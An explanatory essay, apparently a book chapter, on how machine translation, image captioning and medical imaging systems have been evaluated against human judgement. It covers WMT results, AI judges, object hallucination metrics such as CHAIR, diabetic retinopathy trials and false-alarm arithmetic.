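Recent comparisons with human judgements show the same pattern. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces figures from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. When ranking whole systems, a version of BLEU agreed with people almost as well as an AI judge did (0.885 against 0.924, where 1 is perfect). It was much further behind the AI judge when measuring differences between translations of the same passage (0.566 against 0.736).

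AI judges have their own weaknesses. At the 2025 WMT translation contest, automatic measures, including AI judges, ranked Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best systems. Some teams had trained their systems to score well with one of the AI judges.

### Did Microsoft reach parity in translation?

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual raters had scored sentences one by one, and their scores for the system and the human translations did not differ significantly.

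Läubli and colleagues repeated the comparison with professional translators as raters. The raters had no clear preference for the human translations when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they clearly preferred them when they saw whole documents. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence, such as giving the same organisation two different names or using "he" for a woman mentioned earlier.

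Toral and colleagues looked at where the test sentences came from. About half of the "Chinese" sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep some of the original's structure, so it is easier for a machine to translate back into English. The human translators did better than the system on sentences originally written in Chinese. Microsoft's result held for the test as designed, but these two features of the design hid much of the system's disadvantage.

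WMT now guards against both problems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used texts originally written in the source language and had annotators judge the translations with the surrounding document in view.

### How good are the systems now?

The 2025 contest covered 60 systems, and people judged the best of them in about half of the 30 language pairs. The organisers used a program to pick difficult passages from news, social media and speech. For most pairs, annotators marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The organisers sorted the results into groups, with score differences between groups larger than chance would explain.

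Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. The organisers also entered three popular online translation services without naming them, and their best result was third or fourth place, for English into Serbian. General and dedicated systems have become harder to tell apart, though, because all but one of the outside teams used a generative language model, often after further training on translation. One of these systems, Algharb, started from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and took first place for English into Chinese.

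Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. In these examples they did so only for Icelandic:

| From and into | Best machine's average score | Group of the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English–Serbian | 94.4 | fourth |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 92.3 | second |
| Czech–German | 91.6 | second |
| English–Chinese | 90.5 | second |
| English–Czech | 90.1 | third |
| English–Russian | 84.8 | third |
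| English–Icelandic | about 67 | first |

Scores for different languages are not strictly comparable because the annotators differed. A second or fourth place also does not mean that machines now translate better than good translators. Different agencies supplied the human versions, and Kocmi and colleagues think their quality may have varied. Raters who look for errors can also reward a correct but flat translation, which may explain why fiction got the highest scores of any kind of text and may make those scores a poor measure of literary translation. Still, a machine that beats a paid agency's work on hard texts is good enough for many purposes.

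Speech was the hardest material to translate. The best score for English into Russian was 77.0 on speech, against 83.6 on news. The systems could use the original audio, but the transcripts supplied with it came from Whisper, and errors in them probably carried over into the translations.

In 2026 WMT added languages including Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. It also encouraged the people writing its reference translations to start from machine output (WMT, 2026), which makes it harder to compare human and machine translation. An AI judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked machine translations that people had corrected above everything else, and put translations that people had written from scratch in the middle. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may give lower scores to the freer choices people make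 when they translate from scratch.

Tencent's report gives AI-judged scores for 20 of the 2026 language pairs. The first column of scores below averages those from a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge, and the second comes from a judge based on an OpenAI model. The three general-purpose models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Hy-MT3 did not.

| System | Kind | DeepSeek and Qwen judges | OpenAI-based judge |
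|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | general-purpose | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | general-purpose | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general-purpose | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | dedicated | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | online service | 66.5 | 67.0 |

DeepSeek's model helped judge its own output, which may have raised its score, although it also led this group under the OpenAI-based judge. Tencent was testing its own product, which trails GPT-6.1 Sol by four points under one set of judges and by less than one under the other, so the order of the strongest systems is uncertain. The gap between them and the older online service is too large to depend on the choice of judge.

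### Languages with little data

A network learns translation from examples, which are scarce for many languages. For the two least-resourced languages in the 2025 contest, the best system scored 94.5 for English into Bhojpuri, an Indian language related to Hindi, and 11.5 for English into Maasai, which people speak in Kenya and Tanzania. The Maasai score is hard to interpret because the four annotators hardly agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.17), and the human translation didn't reach the top group either. Still, the result doesn't justify relying on a machine for Maasai.

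In a check of all the submissions, six systems often produced the wrong language when asked for Kannada, and many of their outputs contained the script used for Hindi. Six systems also mixed Hindi into their Marathi or wrote mostly in Hindi.

More training greatly improves translation of less-resourced languages. On 64 of these languages paired with English, Tencent's AI judges gave the largest Hy-MT3 model 92.7, compared with 67.8 for its predecessor, which had not covered them. The test sentences have been public since 2022, so some models may have seen them in training. The judges are also less reliable for less-resourced languages. For translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, Tencent's judges gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92.1, while the OpenAI-based judge gave it 71.8.

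A general-purpose model can sometimes translate without further training. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system for eleven languages that searches a collection of existing translations for sentences with similar wording and gives them to Gemini 2.5 Flash as examples. The system had the best BLEU score in nine of 19 tasks, by small margins. BLEU measures how closely translations resemble reference translations, so scoring higher than competitors doesn't mean the translations were good.

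### Fluent translations of something else

Translation networks also hallucinate. In 2018 Lee and colleagues showed that adding a single word to a source sentence could make a network produce a translation unrelated to it. Typing errors, unusual subjects and training data with badly matched sentence pairs can also cause hallucinations. As in speech recognition, the decoder can produce a fluent sentence even when it makes too little use of the source.

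Completely invented translations are rare between major languages. In a 2023 study of large multilingual systems, Guerreiro and colleagues found them in well under 1% of translations between these languages, but much more often for languages with little data, especially when translating out of English. Smaller inaccuracies are common. Tencent's analysis of 5,000 real-world texts found that 21.2% of its older model's translations omitted or added something, and 56.0% had some accuracy problem. Hy-MT3 cut the share with omissions or additions by 74%, which would leave it at between 5% and 6%.

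When a phrase-based system failed, it usually produced clumsy sentences, so readers had reason to be careful. A neural system can make mistakes in flawless prose, and readers who need a translation because they don't know the source language have only the prose to judge it by. The writer can translate the output back into the original language, which can expose an invented passage. This check is imperfect because the second translation may hide a mistake in the first by correcting it.

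### Discharge instructions

In 2019 Khoong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of written instructions for patients going home from an American emergency department into Spanish and Chinese, and had bilingual people check the results. About nine in ten sentences were accurate in Spanish and about eight in ten in Chinese. Most of the errors were harmless, but around 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm.

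Error rates per sentence understate the risk to a patient, who has to follow the whole instruction sheet. If 2% of sentences contain a dangerous error and the errors are independent, a sheet of ten sentences has an 18% chance of containing at least one. At 8%, the chance is 57%. In practice errors cluster in difficult texts, so fewer sheets would be affected, but those would contain more mistakes.

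Google's system has changed since then, and the strongest current models would very probably do better. The study also compared the translations with a perfect standard, but without a machine translation, a patient who speaks little English may go home with instructions only in English. For common languages, it is sensible to have a machine draft the translation and a qualified translator check it before the patient leaves. Unchecked translations are hardest to justify in languages such as Maasai, for which qualified checkers are also likely to be hardest to find.

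## How does a computer describe a picture, and does it describe what is there?

Before 2014, most programs that described pictures used one part to detect objects and another to fit their names into hand-designed sentence templates. In *Show and Tell* (2014), Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues instead borrowed the encoder-decoder method from machine translation. They treated the photograph as the source sentence and the caption as its translation, so a single network could learn the task from photographs captioned by people.

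### From pixels to a sentence

The encoder is a convolutional network that has already learned to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. For captioning, engineers remove its last step, which would produce category names, and keep the list of numbers from the layer before it. The decoder is a recurrent network that works as it does in translation, except that it starts from these numbers. It begins with a special start word and continues until it produces a stop word.

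Suppose a photograph shows two dogs running. As the first word, the decoder gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "two" 0.4. The later probabilities depend on that choice:

| Caption | First word | Second word | Third word | Stop | Whole caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog running | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.120 |
| two dogs running | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.144 |

A program that always took the most probable next word would start with "a" and miss the better caption. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several unfinished captions at each step. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20 and scored about two BLEU points higher than when they kept one.

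The decoder receives the picture only once, at the start. Supplying it again before every word made the captions worse because the network fitted noise in the training images.

On a test set called Pascal, the system scored 59 on a version of BLEU that counts only single words. The best earlier system had scored 25, and people's captions scored about 69. In a second *Show and Tell* article, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) point out that the earlier system did not use image features from deep learning, so better image recognition, rather than the new way of writing sentences, may account for much of the gain.

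### Attention over a picture

One list of numbers for a whole picture can leave out details that the caption needs. In *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), Xu, Ba and colleagues therefore used attention, as Bahdanau and colleagues had done for translation. They took the numbers from an earlier layer of the convolutional network, where each position in a 14 by 14 grid still represents a different part of the picture. The decoder weighted and averaged these 196 vectors before producing each word.

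They also tried a "hard" version, which picks one position at random, using the weights as probabilities. Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through a random choice, so they trained this version with a reinforcement learning method that makes choices more likely if they led to good captions.

Attention did not help on every measure. On COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, the two versions had BLEU scores of 24.3 and 25.0, compared with 24.6 for Google's system, which combined several networks. On METEOR, a measure that also accepts synonyms, they scored 23.9 and 23.0, while the best earlier system scored 20.7. That system used an older image network, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

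Researchers can also display the weights as bright patches on the photograph. When the system wrongly wrote "A woman holding a clock in her hand", Xu and colleagues could see which area it had weighted most for the word "clock". The patches help researchers find mistakes, but they make the network only slightly less opaque, because they don't show why it mistook that object for a clock.

### The 2015 captioning contest

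In 2015 the organisers of COCO held a captioning contest using pictures whose human captions the teams had not seen. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) explains that a central server scored the entries with several automatic measures. The organisers ranked teams by one of these, CIDEr. Like BLEU, it compares runs of words with those in human captions, but it gives more weight to informative words. The organisers also had people judge the 15 most promising entries alongside human captions.

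| | CIDEr | BLEU | Judged at least as good as a person's caption | Judged to be written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system | 0.943 | 0.309 | 27.3% | 31.7% |
| Human captions | 0.854 | 0.217 | 63.8% | 67.5% |

Google's system came first on CIDEr and shared first place with a Microsoft team in the human judging. But the judges clearly preferred the human captions. Even these didn't get 100%, because the judges were comparing one person's caption with another's. With 40 reference captions per picture, the human captions ranked 13th out of 16 on BLEU and sixth on CIDEr.

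This is partly because these measures score captions on shared words rather than shared meaning, as BLEU does in translation, and don't take the picture into account. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". These captions get a high similarity score because they share five words in a row.

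Such measures favour a system that writes the most typical caption. In Google's system, 80% of the top-ranked captions appeared word for word in the training data when the beam size was 20. A person who mentions something unusual about a photograph is less likely to repeat other people's phrases, so an informative caption can get a worse score. Across the contest entries, BLEU scores fell as the judges' ratings for detail rose (a correlation of −0.63).

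Anderson and colleagues proposed a measure, SPICE, that breaks each caption into simple claims, such as "there is a girl" and "the girl is young", and counts how many match. On claims about number alone, the human captions scored 0.095 and Google's system 0.005, so there was little sign that the system could count.

SPICE agreed much better with the judges about which entries were best (a correlation of 0.88, against 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU). But the human captions, which counted as one entry, were far ahead of all the systems, and ranking that entry correctly probably accounts for much of the correlation. When ranking individual captions from another collection, SPICE was hardly better than CIDEr (0.45 against 0.44), and both were well below the agreement between two people (0.73).

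### Objects that are not there

Captioning systems also hallucinate. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised a score called CHAIR to count the objects that a caption mentions but the picture does not contain. It has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

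One system described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects it mentioned (a person, a phone and a bench) was missing from the picture, so the caption's CHAIRi is 1/3. Another system wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which mentions two objects, both in the picture. Across the two captions, one of the five objects mentioned is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/5, and one of the two captions contains a hallucination, so CHAIRs is 1/2. The caption with the imaginary bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while the correct one scored 0.54.

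The program determines what is in each picture by combining COCO's object labels with the objects that people mentioned in their captions. It uses both because people leave things out, and the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables. The score covers only 80 kinds of object and does not count wrong colours, numbers or actions. A system can also improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

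The captioning systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested hallucinated objects, naming things that were not in the picture, in between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions. To find out why, the researchers trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. When a captioning system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture without a fork, the language-only model also predicted "fork" as the most likely last word. The picture-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

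The researchers then removed different parts of one captioning system. The versions that hallucinated more made errors that agreed more with the language-only model. This supports the view that language habits cause many hallucinations, although it is only a correlation across a handful of related systems. The most common hallucinated object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top". If people in the training captions usually sit at tables, predicting "table" after "sitting" lowers the loss even when the picture gives little evidence of one, but the prediction is wrong when a person is sitting on a rock. In a test with combinations of objects that had not occurred together in training, the share of captions with a hallucination rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one of the best systems.

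Training the same system directly for a high CIDEr score raised that score from 107.6 to 117.2 (on a scale where the contest's 0.943 would be 94.3), but it also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. According to *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023), other researchers have also found that the standard measures penalise hallucination too little.

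### Captions from general-purpose models

The systems of 2015 could only write captions, but today's general-purpose models can also do many other tasks with pictures, such as answering questions about them or drafting reports on medical scans. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a small network converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these vectors together with the user's text, which may be a request for a caption.

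Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 write much better captions than their predecessors. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons in which such models' captions were often about as good as people's. But the decoder still generates each word based partly on the words before it, so it can produce a common phrase that doesn't match the picture.

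A longer description is also more likely to contain an error, even if the error rate per object is small. The captions of 2018 were about nine words long, while *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which uses CHAIR to test newer models, asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). CHAIRs scores for short and long descriptions are therefore not comparable.

Researchers also test recognition separately from writing. In a test called POPE, described in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026), a model is asked whether certain objects are in an image, including some that are absent. A model may correctly answer that an object is absent and still mention it when writing freely.

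Models still make many errors on harder tests. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models on tasks that involve several pictures and found an average accuracy of 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 64.4%, followed by GPT-5 with 63.1%. The best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, reached 49.1%. Some of the tasks are designed to induce mistakes, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary caption is wrong. The two leading models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

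### People who can't check the picture

A sighted reader can usually notice that a bench is missing, but blind people generally use a screen reader, a program that reads a page's text aloud, including any description attached to an image. Muehlbradt and Kane cite a 2018 study in which about 72% of images on the web had such a description, but many descriptions are empty or contain only a file name.

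Facebook's users were uploading more than 350 million photographs a day, according to *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (2017), too many for human volunteers to describe. In 2016 Facebook introduced automatic descriptions, which began with "Image may contain" and listed the things its software had recognised. The paper also reports that Wu and colleagues found these descriptions helped visually impaired people interpret photographs and made Facebook more engaging for them. Such a list gives less information than a sentence, but it also contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

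Full sentences can be more misleading. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) studied how six blind or visually impaired people used captions on social media. The participants trusted the captions a lot, and when a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, they tended to imagine details that would reconcile the two. Someone who hears "a plate of food" below a post about a mountain hike might suppose that the photo shows a picnic. In a second experiment, with 100 people, wording that stressed the chance of error made participants more likely to suspect that a caption was wrong.

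The newer models describe pictures much more accurately, even the photographs that blind people take. In an earlier study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, an app that used one of Microsoft's older captioning models had an average accuracy of 1.96 out of 3. In their 2026 study, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks, and its descriptions scored 2.9. Average satisfaction rose from 2.76 to 4.13 out of 5.

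Participants also asked follow-up questions in 68% of their 551 diary entries. The app gave wrong answers to 22.2% of the questions and declined to answer another 10.8%. When a question concerned text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained a hallucination. These results are unsurprisingly worse than the excellent description scores, because a model can stick to the most obvious things in a picture when describing it, whereas the questions were typically about less noticeable details or the exact wording of a label.

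Some of the errors were dangerous and hard to notice, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants used the app to identify medicines and check food for allergens, and rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. All were experienced users of such apps, so beginners might be less careful. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may make fewer of these mistakes.

Blind users can compare several apps or ask a sighted person, but this takes time. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) describes a system that collects several descriptions of the same picture and shows where they differ. The 15 blind and low-vision participants were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims with this system than with a single description, and 14 preferred it. The method works only when the descriptions disagree. If they all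 give the same wrong dose, the agreement may make the user more confident in it.

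## Why did medicine look like the next field, and did the first results survive the clinic?

Captioning systems are hard to score because a photograph can have many good captions. Medical images often raise a narrower question, such as whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist. By 2016 hospitals and screening programmes had large archives of digital images, and researchers could use the diagnoses on file or pay doctors to add them. They could then compare a network's answers with a biopsy or a panel of specialists, and report its sensitivity and specificity.

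A network that had learned to sort everyday photographs could be trained further on medical ones, so the method needed little change. *What is AI?*, a review for dermatologists, lists dermatology, radiology and pathology as the main areas where doctors have applied such networks. All three depend heavily on images. Researchers had tried for over 30 years to classify skin images by computer, with limited accuracy.

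Medicine also had a shortage of specialists. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, if they catch it early, but otherwise it can cause irreversible blindness. Google's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* (2016) cites the lack of specialists in many places where diabetes is common as a reason the company worked on the problem.

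### Diabetic eye disease

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), most of them at Google, trained a convolutional network on 128,175 retinal photographs from the United States and India. They paid 54 American eye doctors and senior trainees to grade the photographs, and each photograph received three to seven grades. The network started from weights learned on ImageNet and produced a score between 0 and 1 for "referable" disease, which is disease serious enough for a specialist to examine. The final score was the average of ten such networks' scores.

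They tested the system on photographs from American screening sites (EyePACS-1) and from three French hospitals that had supplied no training data (Messidor-2). The AUC was 0.99 on both. They also chose two thresholds in advance, one to limit false alarms and one to miss few patients:

| Threshold | Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | EyePACS-1 | 90.3% | 98.1% |
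| Few false alarms | Messidor-2 | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Few missed cases | EyePACS-1 | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Few missed cases | Messidor-2 | 96.1% | 93.9% |

The French results are more impressive because they come from other hospitals in another country. But in both sets, the answer counted as correct was the majority vote of seven or eight ophthalmologists, who often disagreed. When the majority called an EyePACS-1 photograph referable, an average of 78% of the panel had voted that way, and only 20% of these votes were unanimous. The scores therefore measure agreement with a panel, and the network may miss subtle signs that most of the panel would also miss.

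The table also leaves out 1,158 EyePACS-1 photographs, about 12% of those eligible, because the panel didn't consider them fully gradable. A clinic would still have to decide whether to refer those patients. When Gulshan and colleagues counted ungradable photographs as cases to refer, the specificity at the more sensitive threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

They did not test the system in a clinic, and they wrote that further research should determine whether using it would improve care. They also did not know which features the network relied on. They had used photographs from hundreds of sites and many cameras to reduce the risk that the network was exploiting peculiarities of the equipment, but this did not rule out such shortcuts.

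### Skin cancer

In 2017 Esteva and colleagues at Stanford University reported in Nature that a network could recognise skin cancer about as well as dermatologists. They used the same kind of network as Google's eye researchers. According to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*, it was trained first on 1.28 million everyday images and then on 129,450 images of skin.

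In the best-known test, 21 dermatologists looked at images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. The comparison used 376 images in all. Esteva and colleagues also tested how well the network sorted lesions into categories. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* gives the network's accuracy as 72.1% with three broad categories and 55.4% with nine. The two dermatologists it was compared with averaged 65.8% and 54.2%, but with so few doctors, the small difference on nine categories means little.

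The dermatologists had to judge from an image alone. In a consultation they could have felt the lesion, looked at the rest of the skin and asked whether the spot had changed. The images also showed only lesions that a doctor had found suspicious enough to remove for biopsy, so the test is weak evidence of how the network would do on the ordinary moles that worried people might photograph with their phones. Outsiders couldn't easily check the result. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out that Esteva and colleagues did not release their data or test the network on a public benchmark.

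### Predicting illness from hospital records

Deep Patient, the system that Knight described in 2017, worked with hospital records instead of images. In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) used the records of about 700,000 patients in New York's Mount Sinai health system. They represented each patient with 41,072 numbers covering diagnoses, medicines, procedures, tests and the topics of doctors' notes.

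The network learned by filling in blanks. The program set some of a patient's entries to zero, such as a prescription for insulin, and the network had to restore them from the rest of the record. The information had to pass through a layer of only 500 units, which forced the network to use regularities such as the link between insulin and diabetes. This step required no labels. After three rounds, 500 numbers summarised each patient, and a separate, conventional program learned from 200,000 other patients how these numbers related to later diagnoses.

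Miotto and colleagues then predicted which of 78 diseases another 76,214 patients would be diagnosed with over the following year. The average AUC was 0.773, compared with 0.659 when the conventional program used the original records and 0.696 for the best older method of summarising them. The AUC was 0.907 for diabetes with complications and 0.853 for schizophrenia, but below 0.6 for high blood pressure. Among patients who received a new diagnosis within 180 days, the system's top suggestion was correct for 42%, compared with 33% using the original records.

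These comparisons are all between computer methods. Miotto and colleagues did not compare Deep Patient with doctors, try it at another health system or test whether acting on its warnings would help patients. Its data included how often a patient had had each laboratory test, but not the results. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so some of the system's accuracy may have come from their suspicions. That could still be useful, but it is less remarkable than predicting an illness before any doctor suspects it. The researchers could not settle the matter by examining how the system made its predictions. Joel Dudley, who led the project, told Knight that his team could build such models but didn't know how they worked.

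### Hinton's advice on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten. He reasoned that a network could get much more experience than a person. It can go through more scans in days than a radiologist sees in years, and every copy benefits from all that training.

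If the forecast was right, the advice made sense, because someone who started training in 2016 would need years to qualify and would then expect to work for decades. But because qualifying takes years, a country that stopped training radiologists could not quickly replace those who retired if the forecast proved wrong.

The argument also assumes that more experience keeps making a network better. In Google's eye study, accuracy hardly improved beyond about 60,000 training photographs, though Gulshan and colleagues thought that photographs from new clinics might still help. Even if networks come to read scans better than radiologists, as Hinton predicted, they will replace radiologists only if reading scans is most of the job, so his advice could still be wrong.

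### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so it was a good place to use automatic screening. The network also remained accurate on Thai photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports a test on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, again all gradable. The network's sensitivity for referable disease was 97%, compared with 74% for the human graders, though its specificity was slightly lower (96% against 98%).

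Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Previously, a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a result after a nurse photographed their eyes, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. The system was supposed to give a result in ten minutes.

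The system rejected about 21% of the photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses often worked in poorly lit rooms, and slow internet connections delayed the results. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye.

Refusing to grade a bad photograph is much safer than guessing, and a prompt answer for most patients is still better than a ten-week wait. But the rejection rate should not have been a complete surprise, because 25% of the training photographs that Gulshan and colleagues had checked for quality were not fully gradable. Researchers already knew about poor photographs but mostly left them out when they calculated accuracy.

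A larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients as they came in for screening between December 2018 and March 2020. It reports an accuracy of 94.7% in detecting sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The network could therefore recognise the disease in routine care as well as in archived images. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, notes that it left some of the supposed advantages open, for example whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to go to the specialist.

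### Models for COVID-19

In 2020 hundreds of research groups tried to detect COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed the work published between January and early October of that year in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. For the final version, published in 2021, they examined 62 studies in detail and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use, according to the University of Cambridge.

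The published accuracy on X-rays was high, ranging from 88% to 99% for the most common types of network. But the preprint of the review, which covers 61 studies, found a high risk of bias in 54 of them and an unclear risk in the other seven. Only 13 studies reported testing a model on data from another source, and in one of those the researchers had unknowingly used a collection that included their own training data.

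Such accidents were easy to make because people combined public collections that already contained parts of one another. VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* calls the merged collections "Frankenstein" datasets. If the same X-ray is in both the training and the test set, a network can classify it correctly because it has memorized the image.

Some studies took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from children. A model can then score well by distinguishing children from adults, as Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed* explains. Other X-ray models have taken a similar shortcut by learning to recognise the hospital where an image was taken.

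Roberts and colleagues examined publications and did not run the models, so some of the models may have worked better than the published evidence suggested. About a third of the 61 papers also used older methods instead of deep learning. But the review had, if anything, selected the better studies, since it started from 319 relevant papers and dropped more than 250, mostly because they did not describe their methods well enough. The failure illustrates how little a high score means when nobody has checked where the images came from. It is a poor guide to what deep learning can do with good data, because the researchers who built the models were working in an emergency with few images of a new disease.

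### A trial in primary care

The trial of IDx-DR, another system for diabetic eye disease, avoided most of these problems. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care sites, all with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The sites' own staff, who had never photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training.

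The researchers finalized the software, its threshold and their targets before the trial. Abràmoff had founded IDx, the company that made the system and paid for the trial, so an outside contractor blocked the company's access to the software and the results until the data were final. To establish the correct answers, specialist photographers took better pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and an independent reading centre graded them.

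Among the 819 participants with complete results, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and a specificity of 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. Another 40 people had no usable grade from the reading centre. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is below the target but still above the 75% the trial had set out to rule out.

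The system's sensitivity was 87.2%, whereas an almost identical version had reached 97% in the laboratory. Some of the drop reflects a stricter standard, because the reading centre could see signs of disease that were missing from the system's own photographs. The rest probably reflects less experienced photographers and a more typical group of patients. The lower figure is the better estimate of what a clinic would get.

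IDx-DR gave a result for 96% of participants whom the reading centre could grade, a much higher rate than in the Thai clinics, mainly because operators kept trying when a photograph was too poor. Only 65% of participants had good enough photographs at the first attempt. The software flagged poor photographs immediately, and after three failures it prompted the operator to widen the pupils with drops, which 24% of participants needed. A clinic without the time or the drops would have to send many more people away without a result.

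In April 2018 the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, authorised IDx-DR to screen adults with diabetes without a doctor reading the images. According to the trial report, it was the first such authorisation in any field of medicine. The system is easier to interpret than Google's. It has separate detectors for signs that eye doctors already look for, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and another program combines their outputs. But most of the detectors are neural networks, so the design explains only the last step of the decision.

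The trial did not test whether screening with IDx-DR saves people's sight. The system was also not designed to find other eye diseases, and it did not flag six of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. Patients who test negative may not realise that the test does not check for other eye diseases.

Later results depended partly on the definition of the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. The system, now called LumineticsCore, has nevertheless spread to more than 1,000 clinics by the manufacturer's count, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The same paper says that the company, rather than the doctor, accepts contractual liability for the system's results. This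 answers one part of Knight's concern about accountability, but the networks are no easier to understand.

### When most alarms are false

The rarer a disease is, the more of a test's alarms are false. The exact share depends on the prevalence, which is the proportion of people tested who have the disease:

share of alarms that are false = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) / [(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) + sensitivity × prevalence]

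Suppose we screen two groups of 10,000 people using a test with IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7%. In the first group, 30% have the disease, as might happen in a clinic for people with poorly controlled diabetes, while in the second only 0.5% have it, as in screening the general population for an uncommon cancer.

| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 3,000 | 50 |
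| Correct alarms | 2,616 | 44 |
| Missed cases | 384 | 6 |
| False alarms | 651 | 925 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 19.9% | 95.5% |

In the trial, 65 of the 238 alarms (27%) were false. About 24% of the participants had the disease, partly because the researchers had recruited people at higher risk to get enough cases. Among the 500 recruited in the ordinary way, 19% had it, so a somewhat larger share of alarms would be false in routine screening of similar patients.

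The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across groups. Often they don't, because groups with low prevalence tend to have milder cases, which are easier to miss.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. In eye screening, it leads to an examination that guidelines already recommend for people with diabetes, but a false alarm for cancer can lead to weeks of worry and a biopsy. If 0.5% of the people screened had the disease, a test would need a specificity of about 99.6% for half of its alarms to be right. At its stricter threshold, Google's eye network had a specificity of 98.1% and a sensitivity of 90.3% on the American photographs. A test with those figures would give about four false alarms in every five at the same prevalence.

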